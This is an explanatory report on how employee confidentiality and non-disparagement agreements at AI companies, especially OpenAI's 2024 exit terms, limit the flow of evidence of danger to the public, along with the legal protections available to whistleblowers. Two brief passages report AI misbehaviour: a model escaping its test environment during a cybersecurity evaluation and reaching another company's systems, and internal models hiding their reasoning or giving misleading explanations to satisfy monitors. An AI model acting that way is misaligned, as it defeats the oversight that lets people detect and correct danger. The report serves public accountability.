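# Employee speech restrictions at AI companies and the flow of evidence of danger to the public

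## How evidence from inside an AI company reaches the public, and what can stop it

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems, and their employees often learn of a problem before anyone outside does. What they can tell others depends on their contracts, company policy, employment law and, to a large extent, what they expect to happen to them if they talk. The subject drew wide attention in 2024, when news broke that OpenAI had required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or else lose equity they had already earned. Open letters, resignations, dismissals and several bills have followed.

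### Detecting a danger and correcting it

The case for caring about what AI researchers are free to say rests on an argument about how societies correct mistakes. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean people noticing and stopping an AI system that has started to gain power in ways nobody intended. His reasoning extends fairly easily to other dangers, such as a model that can help someone build a weapon. Correction requires that somebody detect the danger, that enough scientists, officials and voters agree it is real, and that somebody be able to act and do so before it is too late.

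Carlsmith thinks humanity may well respond adequately to evidence of danger from AI. Frightening incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led countries like the United States to cut back on nuclear power. But he thinks it is too optimistic to count on early incidents having this effect. People can recognise a problem without being able to solve it, and a company that knows of a danger may press ahead anyway, for profit or because a less careful rival will. He compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem was still growing when he wrote. This is a reason to doubt that letting employees speak freely would be enough to bring about an adequate response.

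Other work also places much of the difficulty in the later steps. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) treats states' capacity to respond as the bottleneck in a crisis. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. Secrecy makes this mismatch worse by leaving lawmakers less time to act. Restrictions on employees therefore directly affect detection and agreement, and the delay they cause affects whether action comes in time.

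The best numbers on how much insiders help detect wrongdoing come from fraud. Whistleblower tips accounted for nearly $53 billion, or around 70%, of the civil fraud money that the US government recovered between 1987 and 2023, according to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. But the law defines fraud fairly precisely and often pays informants a share of what the government recovers. It does neither for worrying AI test results, so the figure indicates what inside information can do under good conditions more than it predicts what will happen in AI.

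Some governments have begun to require AI companies to disclose what they know, but whistleblowers may still be needed. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends that companies share information about their internal systems with selected outsiders, but it also supports whistleblower channels because some threats might still go undetected.

### What employees can see

Unreleased models are the most obvious thing that outsiders cannot examine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public, so an outsider who tests the public product is testing a different system. The gap may grow. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and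 only a fifth expected public release. Twenty people's expectations are weak evidence about the future, but companies already rely more and more on highly capable models for their own research and engineering, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), and a model used this way can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it.

Employees also come across, in the ordinary course of work, what *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) says an overseer would need to know: how the company uses a model internally, how the model scored in evaluations, and what has gone wrong. Outsiders sometimes detect an incident from its effects. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation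 in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An intrusion into another company's computers leaves traces there, but outsiders may be unable to find any trace of an escape that ends inside the developer's own network.

Decisions to skip or hurry a safeguard are even harder to detect from outside. For example, examining the finished GPT-4o would not have revealed how long its testers had. Employees told the press in 2024 that OpenAI had rushed the testing, and this is one of the cases that Luskin thinks the law should cover.

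An employee can give outsiders a warning or insider evidence, and evidence is much more useful to them. A warning is an insider's stated judgement that something is dangerous, without the underlying data, such as "I no longer think we can control the next model." Insider evidence is data, documents or first-hand observations from inside the company that others could check, such as the log of a test in which the model got out of control.

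Real cases mix observations with opinions. In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported the fears of more than two dozen sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios. According to the summary in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or had produced misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. But the employees are unnamed, and readers can't check these observations unless records of the tests come out too. The number of sources makes the report a weighty warning to the public, and a regulator can use it to decide where to look, but it gives a sceptical scientist very little to examine.

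### The routes out

Most concerns go first to a manager, and many presumably go no further. A manager can usually hear the evidence in full and may be able to fix the problem but, like the employee, cannot publish the evidence. Safety staff who report this way may also have less legal protection, because finding problems is their job. An employer may argue that a tester who raised an alarm was "merely doing their job" and deserves no protection as a whistleblower, according to the *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports employees of AI companies. Some companies also let staff bypass their manager. Elon Musk's xAI promises in its safety framework that staff can report non-compliance anonymously and without retaliation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives xAI 75% for its speak-up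 culture but says the promise lacks detail.

The board of directors can overrule the managers. Directors owe the company confidentiality, so a concern that reaches the board normally becomes public only if the company agrees. Reaching the board is also difficult. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2024 open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, asked for an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. The employees also wrote that they did not believe special corporate governance arrangements would be enough to overcome the financial incentive to avoid oversight.

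Regulators can lawfully receive some information that the press cannot. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal think tank LawAI, explains that since 2016 US law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. The regulator may then keep what it learns confidential, sometimes for good reason. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that companies submit the details of their defences against rogue employees confidentially, since a malicious insider could exploit a public version.

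Legislators are less constrained, because they can publish letters and call witnesses. After the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar wrote that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Its findings suggest that an official channel works better with anonymity, protection, financial rewards, advice for people still deciding whether to report, and enough staff. All the cases involve people who did blow the whistle, so the study is less informative about those who considered it and kept quiet.

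An outside evaluator is an independent organisation that a company gives access to so that it can assess safety. Evaluators can receive real insider evidence, are competent to judge it, and do publish, but the company sets the terms. In autumn 2026 Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, a safety non-profit, "employee-like access" to its systems, with an exception for categories such as model architectures (the models' internal designs). OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, and METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. A Wall Street Journal story, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes both arrangements. A company can also withdraw access, and Sayidali and colleagues worry that it might do so just when a tester finds something inconvenient.

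A scientific paper is probably the most effective way to build agreement about a danger, because anyone can examine its methods and data. But an employee needs the company's permission to publish one. Even a published result can be hard to confirm. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which makes independent replication infeasible, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

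Employees who cannot get permission to disclose evidence can take it to the press. A confidentiality agreement binds the employee who signed it but not the reporter, who can publish what an editor is willing to defend. However, reporters who want to protect a source tend to leave out names, dates and documents, the details others would need to confirm the story.

Last, an employee can make a public statement without anyone's approval, in an open letter, a resignation post or an interview. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that loud objections by staff and public resignations matter more as AI progress speeds up, because there will often be no time to wait for legislation. He thinks such pressure works partly because companies fear losing talented people. If he is right, a statement with no data in it can still change what a company does, even if it doesn't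 settle any disagreement among scientists.

### The restrictions and how they work

The people whom an employee can most safely tell are mostly people who will not publish. The restrictions do much to explain why.

A confidentiality agreement, or NDA, prohibits an employee from sharing the employer's non-public information. A non-disparagement clause prohibits criticism of the employer. The clause in OpenAI's exit papers banned even criticism based on publicly known facts, as LawAI describes.

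Suppose a tester finds that an unreleased model gives usable help with a biological weapon in 8 of 20 trials, and her company plans to release it. Under a confidentiality agreement she may not reveal the 8 in 20, or perhaps even that the trials took place, but she may tell a reporter that she thinks the company is careless. Now suppose she has signed only a non-disparagement clause, and the company has published the 8 in 20 itself. She may repeat the number. She may not add that releasing such a model is reckless. If she has signed an agreement with both terms, she can offer the public neither the fact nor the opinion. (Practice is messier than this, since a sufficiently damaging fact may count as disparagement.)

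A confidentiality agreement on its own therefore allows employees to warn the public but prevents them from sharing insider evidence. This may be partly why so much of what AI company employees say in public raises alarm without providing data.

Confidentiality agreements have legitimate purposes. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, by hiring one person who had access to them. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help someone reproduce it. The dispute is over how far the agreements go beyond these purposes. LawAI suggests that some companies write very broad agreements out of caution rather than a particular wish to silence anyone.

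A broad confidentiality agreement can deter employees from reporting even if it would fail in court. Judges sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against genuine whistleblowers, but employees cannot count on it. According to a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, sweeping agreements that are unenforceable still discourage reporting because employees do not know they are unenforceable (cited by Sayidali and colleagues).

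Equity gives employees more to lose by speaking out, because shares or similar units make up a substantial part of pay at many leading companies. Even after equity has vested, meaning the employee has earned it, a contract may let the company cancel it or take it back, which is called a clawback. Private companies have further leverage because staff can often sell their equity only in sales that the company organises, so a former employee excluded from those sales may be unable to sell. A stock-market listing should weaken that leverage. Anthropic's shares were trading by November 2026.

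Pre-publication review is a company's process for approving research that its staff want to publish. Reviewers can remove trade secrets and catch mistakes, but they can also delay, soften or block findings that embarrass the company. When a company blocks a paper, outsiders can't tell that it was ever written.

Arbitration clauses require employees to bring disputes before a private arbitrator instead of a court. These clauses can keep evidence of danger from the public even if they don't restrict what employees say, because arbitration generally doesn't put documents and testimony on the public record as a lawsuit does. If a company dismisses someone for raising an alarm, the public may never learn of the dismissal or the alarm.

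Fear of retaliation underlies all of these obstacles. Employees who speak up risk dismissal, demotion, lost pay, or a bad reputation in an industry with few leading employers. Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and gave another reason, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and colleagues may be deterred from speaking up whichever account is true. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports that many experts valued whistleblower protections, partly as an early-warning system, but several doubted that they work in practice, because employers in other fields have retaliated despite them.

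### Dangers that break no law

Whistleblower laws exist to counter that fear. They forbid employers to punish people who report wrongdoing through the proper channels, and they let employees who are punished sue or complain to an agency. But California's general whistleblower statute, which covers most of the people who work on frontier models, protects only reports that the employer has violated a law or regulation. LawAI considers a case much like the one above. Internal tests show that a model gives extremely effective help to someone making bioweapons after a little effort to get past its safeguards, and the company releases it anyway. The statute does not protect a tester who tells the government about this unless the release broke some law.

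This gap especially affects AI because the technology has developed faster than the rules. LawAI wrote in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that actions that clearly pose serious risks to public safety "may not violate any existing laws". California's SB 53 has closed part of the gap by extending protection to reports of catastrophic risk (LawAI, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*). Federal protection depends on the industry or the kind of misconduct. According to the National Whistleblower Center (NWC), an advocacy group, workers in nuclear energy and aviation have clear statutory protection for raising safety concerns, but AI workers do not. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that existing protections are generally stronger for public employees, while private companies build most of the large models.

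An older legal formula would cover more. It protects a person who reasonably believes that a disclosure reveals a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody broke a law. Federal government employees already have this protection, and Illinois applies a similar test to employees in general. Whether the formula suits AI is disputed. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that an employee may struggle to show that a danger is substantial and specific, because experts disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are and when they might come. It points to a looser test that requires only a reasonable belief that the disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

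Sayidali and colleagues are less worried about the existing wording. They write that courts have applied it for decades without requiring a catastrophe before an employee may speak. This is reassuring for an employee with a test log that shows a model helping with a weapon, but less reassuring for a researcher whose concern is a forecast about a system still in training. That researcher would have to guess, before speaking, how a judge might read the wording.

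## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity, 2024

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had to make a similar guess about a contract, often with millions of dollars in vested equity at stake. Outsiders knew very little about this because those who promised never to criticise the company also promised to keep the terms secret.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike left the company in mid-May 2024, during a run of resignations. Together they had led its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Leike's whole announcement was "I resigned", and outsiders spent several days guessing at the reason. On Friday 17 May, Piper (2024) reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that she had seen OpenAI's exit agreement and that it explained why former staff said so little. The agreement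 cannot explain every case, since Leike gave his reasons that same day, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to CNBC.

Five days later Vox published a second report, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, and reproduced the most important ones. Readers could check the clauses and signatures without having to trust an unnamed source. The leak therefore gave the public direct insider evidence, though about OpenAI's contracts rather than the safety of any model.

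### How the documents worked together

OpenAI's staff held units, which entitled them to part of the profits, rather than ordinary shares. They held these through a holding company called Aestas. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), units normally vested over four years, a quarter of them after the first year and the rest month by month. But anyone who left had 60 days to sign a general release, which gives up legal claims against the employer. Those who did not sign lost all their units, including the vested ones.

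The Aestas agreement does not mention non-disparagement. An employee who read it carefully on joining might have expected to sign a release giving up the right to sue, which is fairly common for departing employees. But the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which left OpenAI considerable room to decide what else it contained.

Employees learned of further conditions when they left. In a separation letter, OpenAI (2024) told departing employees with vested units that they had to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". But the release itself became void if the employee did not sign it within seven days. Employees who signed kept their vested units and received nothing else in return.

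A few of the release's 25 numbered paragraphs contained its most important terms. In paragraph 14, the employee agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The promise also protected the company's officers, directors and equity holders. It had no exception for true statements. It also had no end date, which is why Piper described it as lasting for the rest of the employee's life.

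Paragraph 10 required the employee to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever" from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family, and made the employee liable if any of these people disclosed them. Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it. Strictly, the duty covered the agreement's terms and not its existence, but this makes little difference in practice, because a former employee who told a reporter "I can't criticise OpenAI, I signed something" would be disclosing a term. Outsiders could therefore easily assume that former employees who were silent because of the agreement had no criticisms to make.

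If OpenAI established a breach, it could recover the equity and its legal fees, and the employee was liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur". The contract set no upper limit on those damages, so a former employee considering a critical blog post ten years later would have had no way to work out the most they could lose. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post written after the documents came out, describes this as unlimited personal liability for any harm to the company's finances or reputation. That is a little too strong, since OpenAI would have had to prove both a breach and its losses.

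OpenAI could also apply pressure through tender offers, the equity sales it organised for staff. One in February 2024 valued the company at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The Aestas agreement let the holding company's manager, itself an OpenAI company, decide who could take part. Vox describes a former employee who refused to sign the first set of papers and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped telling him that it could cancel his units and instead told him that he would be shut out of future sales unless he signed.

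The deadlines made it hard to get advice. When one employee asked for another week to review the documents, a representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". According to Vox, most former employees gave in and signed.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

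Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher whose job was to forecast AI progress. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence, and he declined to sign the exit papers. His vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, by his own account in a New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished.

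Kokotajlo had written earlier on the forum LessWrong that the equity was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wrote this in a thread where simeon_c suggested that donors should compensate him. Another user asked whether he meant that the family had $15 left for every $85 he gave up, and he confirmed this. If both the percentage and the dollar figure are right, the family had about $2 million in total and was prepared to be left with about $300,000.

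He wrote that he wanted to remain free to criticise the company in future, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. He was ready to give up most of his family's wealth to keep that freedom. Few people with financial obligations would do the same for a concern they had not yet fully worked out. Some commenters wondered whether he could have done more good by signing and giving the money away. Another thought refusing had been well worth it, because anyone bound by a non-disparagement agreement with a leading AI company should probably not hold a leadership or policy job in AI safety.

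Kokotajlo probably didn't lose his vested equity. Piper reported on 17 May that he had surrendered it, but OpenAI then told all former staff that it had not cancelled anyone's vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Because Kokotajlo had refused to sign, he had not promised to keep the exit terms secret, and he could publicly confirm under his own name that he had been asked to choose between his equity and his freedom to criticise the company.

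However, he pointed out in the same thread that the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined OpenAI still bound him. Refusing to sign the exit agreement had left him free to warn the public but not to share insider evidence.

### What the signatures show

After Piper's article appeared, OpenAI first told her that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources regarded this as a change of policy. When she asked a spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

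On 18 May, Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about potential equity cancellation, said that OpenAI had never used it, and apologised. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. He took the blame for how long it had taken to notice.

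Vox then published the signatures. Kwon and Diane Yoon, who ran the personnel department, had signed the separation letter, which told departing employees they had to sign a release to keep their units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release containing the non-disparagement clause. Altman had signed the Aestas agreement, dated 10 April 2023, both as head of the managing company and on behalf of the members.

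Kwon's position is the hardest to defend, because the letter is short and the threat is in plain English. Altman's is less clear. Gizmodo wrote that the documents "suggest Altman did know". They show that he signed an agreement of more than 50 pages containing the cancellation rule. Chief executives sign long documents drafted by their lawyers, and he may not have read this one closely or remembered it a year later. The rule also doesn't show that he knew what OpenAI had put in the release. But his denial was about the cancellation of equity, which the agreement does provide for. Vox asked how the clauses could have been included without his knowledge, and OpenAI did not directly answer.

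Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, told a federal court in April 2025 that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement" in practices at the company (Fortune, 2025). His declaration was part of a brief filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and by then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor. His view is a reason to be cautious about Altman's denial, but it is weaker evidence than the documents.

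Vox also slightly overstated the reach of a clause in the Aestas agreement. The clause let OpenAI reduce a person's vested equity to zero if it had removed them on certain grounds, such as misconduct amounting to "cause", or a good-faith judgement that keeping them as a member would do the company material harm. Vox described it as covering any employee OpenAI dismissed, at the company's "sole and absolute discretion". Even the narrower clause could reach critics, because a company might well decide that keeping a public critic as a member would do it material harm.

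### What OpenAI withdrew and what it kept

Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May. On 23 May OpenAI sent its former employees a memo, seen by CNBC, saying that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, "regardless of whether you executed the Agreement". The company also said that it would not enforce the non-disparagement clauses or the clauses against soliciting its staff and business partners, and that it would remove non-disparagement from its standard exit papers. A spokesperson said that OpenAI was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only now.

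That was a substantial retreat, only six days after the first article. The one stated exception was for mutual non-disparagement clauses, in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly described the company as releasing "a majority" of past employees. People usually get mutual clauses by negotiating, and senior people are in the best position to negotiate, so the exception may have covered a small number of people who knew a great deal.

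OpenAI's promise about equity also left open whether former employees would be able to sell it. As of 22 May, the company had said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that it did not expect this to change. Vox noted that OpenAI had not committed to letting critics, or people who refused to sign, take part in future sales.

The most important restriction to survive was confidentiality. Employees had accepted it on joining, and the exit release restated it broadly, covering not only trade secrets and computer programs but also "policies, operational procedures, staffing, practices, contract provisions and philosophies". A former employee needed written consent from the chief operating officer to disclose any of it. Under that definition, the result of a safety test is confidential, and so is a decision by managers to cut the test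 short. The release also required departing employees to hand over every company document they had, so even someone willing to take the legal risk would have had to speak from memory.

People who signed had also given up legal claims, and neither CNBC nor Bloomberg mentions any change to this. The claims they gave up include retaliation and "whistleblowing (under federal or state law)", except where the law forbids waiving them. So an employee whom OpenAI had pushed out for raising a safety concern, and who then signed to keep her equity, might have regained the right to complain about it publicly but not the right to sue.

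After OpenAI stopped enforcing most of the non-disparagement clauses, the public heard more criticism of the company but not much more evidence of danger. In June, Kokotajlo and others published the "Right to Warn" letter. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that readers looking for dramatic allegations would be disappointed, and suggested that agreements signed as a condition of employment might still be preventing insiders from saying more. Insiders may also have had little more to tell, and only a few weeks had passed since OpenAI stopped enforcing the clauses.

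### Whether the terms would have held up

Much of what OpenAI threatened might have failed in court. A contract normally needs consideration, meaning each side must give something in return for what it gets. OpenAI offered employees only equity they had already earned in return for signing, and a promise to let people keep what is already theirs does not ordinarily count as consideration. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

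OpenAI would presumably have replied that the equity had never been unconditional. Staff had received their units on the understanding that they would sign a release when they left, so letting them keep the units was worth something. But the condition was a release of claims, which is different from a lifelong promise about speech. The Aestas agreement also barred OpenAI from using the release to reduce a leaver's rights over actions that took place after the departure. That restriction makes sense for a document that settles old disputes, but is hard to reconcile with one that restricts speech for life. OpenAI could still have pointed to the words "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". The employee seems to have the better argument, but would not have been certain to win.

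Labour law would have helped some departing employees. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their working conditions, and in 2023 the board that enforces it ruled that an employer can break the law merely by offering a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. But the Act excludes managers and supervisors, and it is unclear how far it protects a researcher who criticises a product as dangerous to the public when the criticism is unrelated to working conditions. OpenAI's release did include an exception for rights under the Act, "to the extent that such rights cannot be waived by agreement", but an employee would need to know a fair amount of labour law to make use of it.

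Departing employees had a financial reason to sign even if they doubted that a cancellation of their vested equity would stand. For an employee with $1.7 million in vested units who thinks there is only a one in ten chance that it would, refusing to sign has an expected cost of $170,000 before legal fees. Signing costs her no money, so she will probably sign unless she already has something important to say.

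Challenging the clause after signing would also have been expensive. The release sent disputes to arbitration, with the two sides sharing the cost, and the loser generally had to pay the winner's legal fees. Because the arbitration was private, even if a former employee won, the next person to leave might never have heard about it. The duty of secrecy also made it difficult for people who had signed to discuss the terms with each other or share the cost of a legal opinion.

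Uncertainty about scope made people even more cautious. One participant in the LessWrong discussion reported that people who have signed such agreements don't feel comfortable working out what they are allowed to say, so they share almost nothing about the organisation. Another had signed OpenAI confidentiality agreements at least three times, for a month's work, an event and a talk, and thought them perfectly reasonable. Both can be right, because an agreement covering specific information is much less of a burden than one whose limits are unclear.

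### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint about the agreements with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, and on 1 July their lawyers wrote to its chair, Gary Gensler. They asked the commissioners to immediately approve an investigation into OpenAI's earlier NDAs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). The letter became public on 13 July after the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, who had received it from whistleblowers, shared a copy with reporters, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

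The complaint relied on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which prohibits impeding anyone from communicating with the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. The SEC can act against the wording of a contract before the company uses it against anyone, so OpenAI's defence that it had never cancelled any equity would not have settled the matter.

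In Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from a law firm that specialises in whistleblower cases, the allegation is that OpenAI's contracts blocked employees from raising concerns with federal regulators. The exit release that Vox published only partly bears this out. Paragraph 5 expressly allows the employee to file charges with any state or federal agency and to give information to its investigations. (The complaint covered other agreements too, including employment contracts, so its authors may have had stronger examples.)

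But an employee who read the whole release could easily have been unsure whether she was allowed to talk to regulators. The permission in paragraph 5 appears in a passage about lawsuits, while the confidentiality paragraph requires the chief operating officer's consent for any disclosure and includes no exception for regulators. If a government agency ordered a former employee to hand over information, she had to notify OpenAI's personnel department promptly. This term is common in commercial contracts but unwelcome to someone who hopes to remain anonymous.

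The release also made employees give up any "monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursued claims on their behalf. The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of large penalties, and Grassley said that OpenAI's practices appeared to have a chilling effect on whistleblowers' right to "receive due compensation". It is debatable whether the waiver covered those awards, because a later paragraph limits it to recovery from OpenAI, and the SEC pays awards out of its own fund. In 2023, the SEC had fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that let former staff report to agencies but made them give up any award.

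Even a complete victory under Rule 21F-17 would have protected only communication with the SEC about securities violations. A model that helps people make weapons is not a securities violation, although lying to investors about it could be. The rule also does not cover disclosures to scientists or the press.

The SEC had responded to the complaint by mid-July, according to Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for the whistleblowers. The Washington Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation, which it normally keeps confidential (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman, concerned that the agreements "may be stifling your employees from making protected disclosures to government regulators". A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields from retaliation because of what it contains and who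 receives it. A senator can press for the right to make one without first deciding whether the concern behind it is correct.

### Internal channels, and similar terms at Anthropic

OpenAI maintained that staff already had ways to raise concerns. When the "Right to Warn" letter appeared, OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held pointed to an anonymous integrity hotline. The company later published a Raising Concerns Policy, which describes its internal channels, prohibits retaliation and recognises that employees may report to government agencies. Publishing the policy was useful because outsiders can now compare OpenAI's promises with how it treats people. But a hotline informs only the company, and the letter's signatories had objected to being unable to raise concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

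In the summer of 2024, people in the AI safety community reported that some of Anthropic's severance agreements, like OpenAI's, had included a non-disparagement clause and barred the signer from revealing it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company had recognised that such clauses conflicted with its mission and had begun removing them in June. He wrote that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against a person who wanted to raise safety concerns.

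OpenAI put more pressure on departing employees than Anthropic did. It had threatened to take away what they had already earned, whereas severance is extra money, so a person who turns it down is no worse off than before. But secrecy at both companies made a former employee's silence equally hard for outsiders to interpret. Anthropic's assurance also left some doubt about criticism on subjects other than safety. A former employee who thought the company had misled its customers, for example, would have had to decide whether this was a safety concern before she could be sure she was allowed to mention it.

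## The "Right to Warn" letter and what its signatories disclosed

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had sent its memo giving most of its former staff back the right to criticise it. The signatories wanted every leading AI company to grant that right, and they also wanted protection for people who disclose confidential information about risks.

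Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic, and Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind. Four current and two former OpenAI employees signed anonymously, and no current OpenAI employee signed by name. Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, said that the current employees feared retaliation, according to the New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished. The well-known computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

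Nanda said he had nothing he currently wanted to warn about at either of his employers. He signed partly to make clear that the request was not only about OpenAI. His explanation fits the letter, which proposes how people should be able to report dangers but does not describe a specific one.

### The argument

The signatories say that AI could do serious harm, from deeper inequality to a loss of control that ends in human extinction, and that the companies themselves accept this. They claim that companies know a great deal that the public doesn't about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how likely various harms are. In their view, companies have only weak duties to share this information with governments, none to share it with civil society, and a financial motive to withhold it. Employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but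 confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking. Whistleblower laws offer limited help because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks are not yet regulated.

The claim about weak duties was fair for the United States at the time. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the Department of Commerce about their development and safety-testing plans, but, as TIME pointed out, it didn't require anyone to make these disclosures public.

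OpenAI's history gave some support to the signatories' doubts about special governance structures. The company's non-profit board had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, but it could not enforce its decision when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to quit, and he was back within days. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, later said that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Verma and Tiku, in *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers*, quote her as saying that this made it basically impossible for the board to know how well those processes worked. A law firm's investigation and the new board cleared Altman, according to The Decoder.

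Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, made a narrower case that is easier to defend. He argued that AI companies mostly reassure the public with voluntary commitments, and that outsiders have no good way to tell whether the companies keep them. His example was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for testing new models for catastrophic risks. He thought the framework was well drafted, but that the staff carrying it out might get too little time to do the work properly and would have nobody to tell except the company.

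### The first three principles

Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce any agreement that bans criticism over risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. OpenAI had already conceded much of this, and was going further in one respect by dropping non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers for all criticism, not just criticism over risk.

The form of the concession still worried people. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, collects several former employees' accounts of the emails they received. Some emails said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, an intention it could later change. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded METR, noted that changing her agreement required a document signed by both sides, so the legal status of an email was unclear. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, received a clear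 release from non-disparagement but didn't feel able to mention it, because he was still bound not to reveal that the agreement existed. He asked OpenAI for permission and received it.

The phrase "any vested economic benefit" would also cover the sales in which staff turn equity into cash. CNBC, as quoted by thezvi, reported that in at least two of these sales former employees could sell at most $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell $10 million. Applying a limit to everyone who leaves isn't retaliation, but barring a single critic from selling would be.

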